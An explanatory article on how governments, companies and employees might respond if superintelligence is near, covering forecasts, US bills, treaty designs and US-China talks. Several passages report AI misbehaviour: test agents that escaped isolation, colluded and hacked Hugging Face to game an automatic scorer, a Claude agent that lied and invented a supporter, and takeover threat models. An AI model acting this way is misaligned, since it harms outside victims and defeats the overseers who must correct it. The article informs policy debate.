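# How society could respond if superintelligence is near: accountability and public pressure

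## What does it mean to say that superintelligence is near, and who says so?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. Nobody has built it, but in 2026 several people who run, advise or work for frontier companies (those that build the most capable AI models) said publicly that it could arrive within a few years, or even within one, and that people might then be unable to control it. Most proposals for how governments, companies and citizens should respond rest on two claims, that superintelligence is near and that it is dangerous. Well-informed people dispute both.

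People use "superintelligence" to mean different things, so forecasters who give different dates for it may be predicting different things. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, gives the common definition, AI with intellect beyond human capability, which doesn't specify how far beyond or at which tasks. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, had in mind systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have little chance of competing with or controlling. Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, uses the word for a tool that ordinary people will use.

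### Why automated research could shorten the time to respond

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. People now decide which experiments to run and which training methods to keep, while AI models do a growing part of the work. Once a model can do all of it, a company can run thousands of copies day and night on the chips it already owns. Those copies find ways to train a better model on the same chips. The new model is also better at research, so the next improvement may come sooner.

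Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts that this will happen soon, described the strong version in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In that version, with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of human-made data, AI keeps finding efficiencies for "many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out", and the world makes roughly ten years of progress in six months.

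Whether the loop runs away depends on whether each gain makes the next one quicker. Research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, and the researchers have to improve fast enough to make up for that. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose AI capability, however one measures it, doubles in the first year. If every doubling takes as long as the first, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold gain) take ten years. If each takes 30% longer than the one before, they take about 43 years. If each takes 30% less time, they take a little over three years, and the last five all fall within the final six months.

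That bunching at the end worries people. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the gap between automated AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might be a year or less. Governments rarely pass and enforce a law in that time. Companies are not necessarily quicker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thinks they would need months, possibly six to twelve, just to repair their security. At the pace Erdil described, ten to twenty years of ordinary progress would happen during that repair.

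The warnings of 2026 about where the loop could lead mostly concern loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, also lists new weapons and a takeover by whichever humans control the superintelligence.

### Pacing, pause and prohibition

"Slowdown" is the general word for holding development back, and people who argue over it often have different measures in mind.

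Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow without stopping development. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a form of pacing in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready when it comes.

A pause stops some kinds of development for a set time or until a condition is met. Christiano says companies should pause improvements to their training algorithms "right now" and not resume until their security is good enough to prevent theft.

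A prohibition is a legal ban on building superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wants Congress to enact one, along with a pause on advanced AI development.

The difference between these measures matters because an objection to one may not apply to another. If nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, a prohibition is hard to apply, whereas a limit on the rate of growth doesn't require that prediction. If a rival can steal research as fast as a careful company produces it, the company gains little time by pacing its work, but Christiano's pause is meant to address that theft.

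### Who says that it is near

The claim that drew most attention came from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who posted an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on X on 22 November 2026. He was responding to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's model Claude. He released it on 20 November in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Wang wrote that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis. He inferred that models will be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted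 in Lichtenberg, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, 2026). He also pointed to two years of advances in coding, cyber capabilities and AI agents (The New Indian Express, *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*, 2026). He found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" if self-improvement ran wholly unconstrained.

Wang complained of "lazy thinking" in an industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable and asks only how to build it safely. When commentators on the left and the right reacted with alarm, he answered that "this path is not inevitable". He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg's call for companies to spend most of their computing power on customers instead of on self-improving AI. Dividing computing power that way would be a mild form of pacing.

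How much does the essay prove? The Riemann proof has passed a computer's check of every step, and it is very strong evidence about mathematics, where such checks are possible. It says less about work in which nobody can check an answer so cheaply, and the know-how, plumbing and experimentation that Wang waves past may turn out to be most of what remains. He has an interest, too. Lichtenberg notes that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion this year, and investors in such a company like to hear that the product is close. (They presumably care less to hear that it may escape.)

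Christiano is harder to dismiss as someone selling a product, though he has close ties to the field. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he does not speak for it. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening claim of his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

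A week later he gave Patel figures for the coming year alone. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence if companies do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover nearer 10% than 1%, or well above 10% if companies race ahead without precautions. Dividing the takeover risk by the one-in-three does not give the chance that superintelligence, once built, seizes control, because the one-in-three assumes no slowing and the 10% allows for some. These figures are one well-placed person's judgement. He based them partly on hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, so his evidence partly overlaps with Wang's.

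Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, hosted the lectures. He said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He focused more on control than on dates. He said that training rewards a model for answers that people like, which is "not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". He compared human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation earlier in the year, in which a Claude agent met resistance from the human maintainer of a software project and responded by lying and inventing a supporter.

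Others agree that superintelligence is near but agree on little else. Employees of AI companies had already stated in July 2026 that the companies may be close to automating AI research. Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years", but he disputes the danger and is surprised that the talk of AI developers is "so filled with doom". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes that the world is in the early stages of "the singularity", which he defines as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. That could be true today even if superintelligence does not yet exist.

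Researchers' numerical forecasts vary widely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated Erdil on Patel's podcast in November, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave Patel his forecast in August.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if companies do not slow |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | Slightly likelier than not in 2027 |
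| Greenblatt | AI research fully automated | Around 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt | AI better than all humans on the job | Median around 2033 |
| Erdil | Runaway progress from software alone | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Greenblatt expects a shorter gap between the two milestones than his dates suggest. If AI fully automated AI research, he would expect the second milestone within about a year. Cotra and Kokotajlo expect a similar gap, and the three disagree mainly about when the feedback loop of AI improving AI will start. Erdil doubts that the loop would go far once it started.

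### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

All these are forecasts. In the summer of 2026 an actual event, on a much smaller scale, gave both sides something to argue from.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment it had closed off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached its internal data and credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote the next day to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the intruders until 20 July, according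 to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined the records at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving it as intended. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers.

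Before July, people who spoke of AI escaping its makers' control were describing a thought experiment or a laboratory demonstration. Afterwards they could point to a real incident with a date and a named victim. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" to the world. The failure of oversight probably changed the argument as much as the break-in did. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. Anyone who proposes relying on companies to notice trouble in time now has to explain what happened that week in July. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes Christiano's takeover scenario as the same incident "on steroids", with the agents taking over the company that made them.

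Two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, quickly cited the incident as an example when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the incident, so the incident helped the case for the bill but didn't prompt it.

Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep offered a less alarming reading, telling Muncaster that the AI did not design the experiment, lower the guardrails or decide to carry on after the warnings: "Humans did that." He is right about the chain of decisions, and OpenAI did regain control. The incident is also limited evidence that superintelligence is near. It showed hundreds of agents co-operating skilfully on a task nobody had set them, which falls short of outperforming people at everything.

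### The case that it is not near

Erdil takes the most careful sceptical position, partly because he concedes so much. He does not call the runaway loop impossible, and he expects that within the next year AI will be able to beat any commercial video game and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. But he argues that better AI researchers would still share a fixed pool of chips for experiments and a fixed stock of real data, and he sees too little evidence that cleverness alone can get the many successive gains the loop needs from these resources. Kokotajlo replies that fully automating research will probably speed up progress a great deal, though he is not certain, and that present weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will then "melt away relatively quickly". Neither can point to an example of the loop, because nobody has yet fully automated AI research.

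Another doubt is whether AI research is the kind of work that AI does well. Models have improved fastest where a machine can score the answer. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) takes up a comment by Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning fuzzy goals into something that can be scored without the model gaming the score, and that this needs expensive data and test environments. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered that good scores already exist: how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also cited a study he had paid for, covering 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model) than better model designs did.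 This partly supports Wu, since it makes data central, but Patel argued that the better data came mostly from filtering and synthetic text, which is ordinary machine-learning work and so could be automated.

The Hugging Face agents are also relevant to this dispute. They were very capable but spent nearly all of their effort on fooling a scorer. An automated laboratory that relied on such agents might report great progress while making little.

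A reader called Jim told Patel that he works with AI all day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel largely agreed. He said current systems are worse than humans at almost everything, and a model that solves Millennium Prize problems still cannot do his video editor's job. But he claims that narrow skill at AI research would be enough, because it could fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year. Jim's experience therefore counts against superintelligence being almost here, but has no bearing on whether the loop could start from current systems.

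### Deciding before anyone knows

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ by a factor of about three to five on the chance of a runaway loop within three years. Patel reports that both thought this gap was smaller than it sounds and wanted a serious plan either way. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the loop has probability *p*, acting too late does harm *L*, and acting early needlessly does harm *C*. Acting early is then the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. At 50%, acting too late only has to be worse than acting needlessly. At 20% it has to be more than four times as bad, and at 10% more than nine times. Someone who thinks being late could end human self-government will want to act at any of these probabilities, but someone who thinks the danger is modest and the benefits are large may hold off even at 50%.

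Waiting and acting early both have drawbacks. Waiting for proof that AI has automated its own research could leave a year or less to respond, and Christiano fears that by then a slowdown would be very painful. If companies stopped halfway for safety's sake, an adversary could steal the models or the methods and carry on. Acting early would delay any benefits of the technology, which could include drastically longer healthy lives, according to Forethought's paper. It may also use up political will too soon. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and Patel headed their conversation with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

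The calculation also assumes that early action works and that every form of it has the same downside. Christiano's pause would cover only the improvement of training algorithms and would end once the companies had secured their systems, perhaps after six to twelve months. A delay until 2040 would have a far larger downside if the sceptics are right about the danger, but would give far more time if they are wrong.

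## What could governments do?

So far, governments have mostly let companies set the pace of AI development. They could instead supervise the companies, ban some kinds of AI, or bind one another by treaty. Most detailed proposals concern the United States and China, where nearly all frontier companies are.

### Going on as now

US federal law does not require companies to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. Some states make companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but a company that does both can still develop models as fast as it likes.

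President Donald Trump resists a slowdown because of competition with China. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also said that the United States leads China "by a lot" and will keep its lead. An Associated Press report published by Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), noted that his resistance to oversight puts him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

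A country that slows down alone risks letting its rival get superintelligence first and keep the advantage. This worry assumes that the winner can control what it has built, which Christiano and Hinton doubt. It also depends on the size of the lead. If the United States is far ahead, it could use some of its lead to take precautions and still finish first. The case against slowing down alone is stronger if the lead is small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the lead is small enough for the nearest Chinese company to catch up around six months into an American pause. It concludes that the two countries should stop together.

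A government could stay on its present course while preparing for possible limits on AI. The think tank IFP recommends that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, set up a consortium with industry to build verification technology, meaning tools that let one party check what another's chips are doing. The consortium would create hardware testbeds, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would develop their own ways to monitor the other side's computing power without its help. These steps would not restrict AI, but they would shorten the wait between a decision to limit it and a limit that a rival could check. Since IFP also wants to extend the American lead, a president who sees AI as a race could accept much of the list.

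### Three bills to regulate frontier AI

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a news site on AI policy. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

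| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Approval needed before a company releases an advanced model | Sen. Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, one Republican backer |

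Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could block a model they found dangerous, but they would have to argue each case because they would have no binding standard to measure it against. The other bills would lead to similar arguments. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants the government to have the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

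The release of a model triggers the MONITOR Act. That is a convenient time for a regulator to step in, but some of the danger comes earlier. The Hugging Face attack began in a test inside OpenAI, and a requirement to seek approval before release would not by itself have covered that test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the government be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial release, and Lifland agrees.

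The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as allowing pacing by law. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the period. Lifland and colleagues modelled this rule on the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In their median result, it delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They stress how uncertain both figures are. On these numbers, a fixed wait of that length would help, but it would not make a fast takeoff slow.

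The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Zuckerberg has asked companies to do something similar voluntarily. A cap has the practical advantage that regulators can count chips, whereas nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is.

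Timing is a problem for all these bills, especially the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. That would be early enough if AI research is automated around 2030 or 2031, as Greenblatt forecasts, but probably too late on Kokotajlo's forecast. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will also lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

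### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont first tried to slow AI by targeting data centres. On 25 March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted safeguards against the dangers of AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The rule would be easy to enforce because a large data centre is hard to hide, but companies could keep training models in the data centres they already had.

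Bernie Sanders' next bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, targets the AI itself. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced it on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a ban that would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

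The first test sets a much lower bar than the usual definition. It covers systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the wording in the summary could have outlawed a product already on sale. The Associated Press and Roll Call, reporting on the bill as unveiled, both describe AI that exceeds human cognition, which is a higher bar. A court's ruling on a particular system could therefore depend on whether the law says "match" or "exceed".

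The bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's list of these includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Read strictly, the deception criterion could cover models that companies already sell, since the Claude agent in Christiano's example deceived a software maintainer. Casar evidently has a narrower reading in mind, because he said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of future medical breakthroughs.

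Alongside the ban, the bill would temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. These conditions are administrative and don't require a scientific finding that AI has become safe. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department unstaffed, or end it quickly with weak rules.

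After the pause, companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced model and get its approval before deploying the model publicly. A board of experts would advise the department. Its staff would watch frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of any they found, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody had built. (How one destroys a system that can overthrow a government is a question the summary leaves to the department.)

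People who tried to break or evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders's office compares to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on weaker rules. Critics, some of them in the industry, also told Casar that the United States should not impose a pause on its own companies without an international agreement. The bill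 would partly address this objection by directing the new department to work with the State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, but the American pause would not depend on those agreements.

### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, drafted the sort of agreement that those critics want. Their draft, published in November 2025, shows how governments might carry out the prohibition that signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence had asked for a month earlier. It begins with the United States and China because neither can stop superintelligence alone. Scher and colleagues think that even if both countries stopped developing it, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the coalition has to bring in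 or restrain everyone else.

Under the draft, members would promise not to build superintelligence and not to permit work that "materially" advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so superhuman in its thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the draft includes a presumption that any AI development which breaks its limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a company intended.

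An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under the council would administer the limits and inspections.

The agreement would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to get the coalition's approval, accept monitoring and use only methods on an approved list. The agreement would forbid runs above 10²⁴. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³.

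To enforce a limit on computation, governments have to know where the chips are. They would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the few factories that can make them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

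The agreement would also prohibit research that makes frontier models more capable or helps people evade verification. Its proponents say they dislike this ban but think the rest of the agreement would fail without it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations.

Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. The restrictions would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Signs of that might include a research field that had succeeded for years at making AI systems safe and a wide consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence.

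### One training run under the draft agreement

Suppose a company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights it published in 2025. Training would take a little under two months on 2,000 H100s running at half their peak speed.

The coalition refuses the plan because it calls for five times the upper threshold, without having to decide whether this particular model would be dangerous. The company can't lower the count by switching to less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster, because the rules use the higher of the total operations and their equivalent in standard 16-bit arithmetic. If it gave an old model more training instead, it would be limited to 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of what it wants.

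So the company cuts the run to 8 × 10²³ FLOP and applies for approval. It may use only approved methods. Because its 2,000 chips are far more than 16, it must train in a monitored facility, where inspectors confirm that the chips are doing the job the company described. The run takes about nine days.

Suppose the company instead cheats and carries out the original plan in secret. A room with 16 H100s needs no monitoring, but at the same half speed it would take about 20 years to finish. Linking many such rooms would not be a legal way to speed this up, because chips networked to share a job count as one cluster. The company would also have to obtain all those chips while governments were tracking sales.

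The company's best option would be to wait. Better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the original 5 × 10²⁴ would fall to about 5.6 × 10²³ in two years, and the company could ask permission to train an equally capable model. In under six years the figure would fall below 10²², and the company would no longer need permission. A single discovery can cut it faster than the trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A limit on computation without a limit on research would therefore lose its effect within a few years.

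Part of the draft may already be out of date. Its authors believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, before anyone had built the dangerous systems. They warned that once an AI could automate much of AI research, controls on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also need to supervise how people used existing models. AI models now do a growing part of that research, so a government that adopted the draft today would probably have to add this more intrusive supervision.

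No government has taken up the proposed agreement. The authors concede that it would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say the political will doesn't exist, and they offer a staged version that would start with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

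The AI Futures Project has proposed a less severe deal, in which development continues under a limit that rises over time. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of how its six authors think the United States and China should handle the technology, a course they call Plan A. In the story, the two governments make their deal in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

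Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the plan would work. The blog's author contributed some of the plan's text, so this is a supporter's account. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They would then find the existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors could inspect. By the plan's estimate, this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

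Each country would still regulate its own companies but could see what the other's companies were doing. Companies would publish everything about how they train their models, but would keep customers' conversations and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Companies that were behind could then catch up, and no single company or government would own the only powerful AI.

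Starting in the early 2030s, the two governments would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and by the same amount. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. People would keep these AIs in guarded data centres, with other AIs watching them and human monitors checking anything suspicious, and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. In the story this takes until about 2040, but the pause could continue if it took longer.

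Under a deal of this kind, countries would accumulate more chips than they would under a complete halt. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal then collapsed, the countries would start racing again with perhaps ten or a hundred times more computing power than before. He proposes making the build-up reversible by destroying the data centres built under the deal if it broke down. This is known as "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

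The two designs differ most sharply on research. Scher and colleagues would restrict it, because better methods eventually let people build dangerous models on a few chips. The AI Futures Project would publish nearly all of it, because secrecy hides danger and concentrates power. Publication would also help anyone developing AI in secret. The project replies that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, and would meanwhile fall behind the open projects. Still, Plan A can't continue indefinitely, because a few hidden machines become more dangerous each year as chips and methods improve.

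In the story, China has two reasons to sign the deal. It shares some of the American worries about losing control, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But an American president who believes, as Trump does, that his country is far ahead would have to give up the very lead that makes the deal attractive to China. To agree, he would have to fear superintelligence itself more than coming second.

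The story gets past this difficulty by assuming a wise American government. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't take for granted the political change that the policy needs. The criticism is fair if the story is treated as evidence that Plan A could happen, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues present Plan A as a recommendation and do not expect governments to follow it. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%, and that they give a deal, once made, about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A in force, but he defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

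Another political gap in the story is that the government never takes over the AI companies, as a reader points out in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. The reader thinks an existing law, the Defense Production Act, would allow a takeover, and that politicians competing to sound tough on AI might find it easier to win support for one than for a treaty.

Both international designs also need equipment that is not ready. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on it. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion and perhaps add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If governments agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to switch off data centres and rely on inspectors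 and satellites until the equipment was ready, according to David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*.

### The fallback if China refuses

Plan B is the project's alternative for a world without a deal. On 1 December 2026, Lifland set out how the United States would come to adopt it. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard for a deal, either Plan A or a stricter halt. The United States would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. It would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

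Under Plan B, the US would try to stay ahead, as Trump wants, but would use any lead beyond the necessary minimum to work on safety. This would require very good intelligence. If American officials overestimated China's progress, they would rush unnecessarily, and if they underestimated it, they could slow down too much and lose the race.

Lifland's order of events also differs from the story's, in which a deal comes first. Kokotajlo now agrees with Lifland that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, pausing first would set the United States back less than Trump fears. But if Chinese companies can advance on their own, the pause would use up the American lead, which Lifland thinks is far shorter than the many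 years he wants.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI at the highest level, but they have agreed to very little that anyone could check. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That week, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

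The United States announced more modest results from the summit: a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports both accounts. They are compatible, but "guardrails" could mean almost anything, and China's principle comes with no means of enforcement.

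The most specific claim came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even if both leaders did agree to this, a country could honour the commitment while building superintelligence as fast as possible, because it covers only the use of AI in war.

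None of these items includes a cap on training runs, a count of chips or inspections. The incident channel comes closest to the proposals, since Scher and colleagues would begin their staged agreement with this kind of confidence-building. Its value will depend on whether either government uses it to report an accident that it would rather keep quiet.

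## What could AI companies and their employees do?

A company can slow its own work without waiting for a law or treaty, and its employees can press it to do so. Both happened on a modest scale in the second half of 2026.

### The employees' statement

Employees of frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, and 1,171 of them had signed it by the next day. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, by Fist and Khan of IFP, later reported more than 1,300 signatories, from every US frontier company. They include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. A signature doesn't commit the signatory's employer, and Amodei is the only chief executive among the first twenty names on the list.

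The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They argued that the world may need "the option to buy time" and does not currently have it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car until someone can turn it off.

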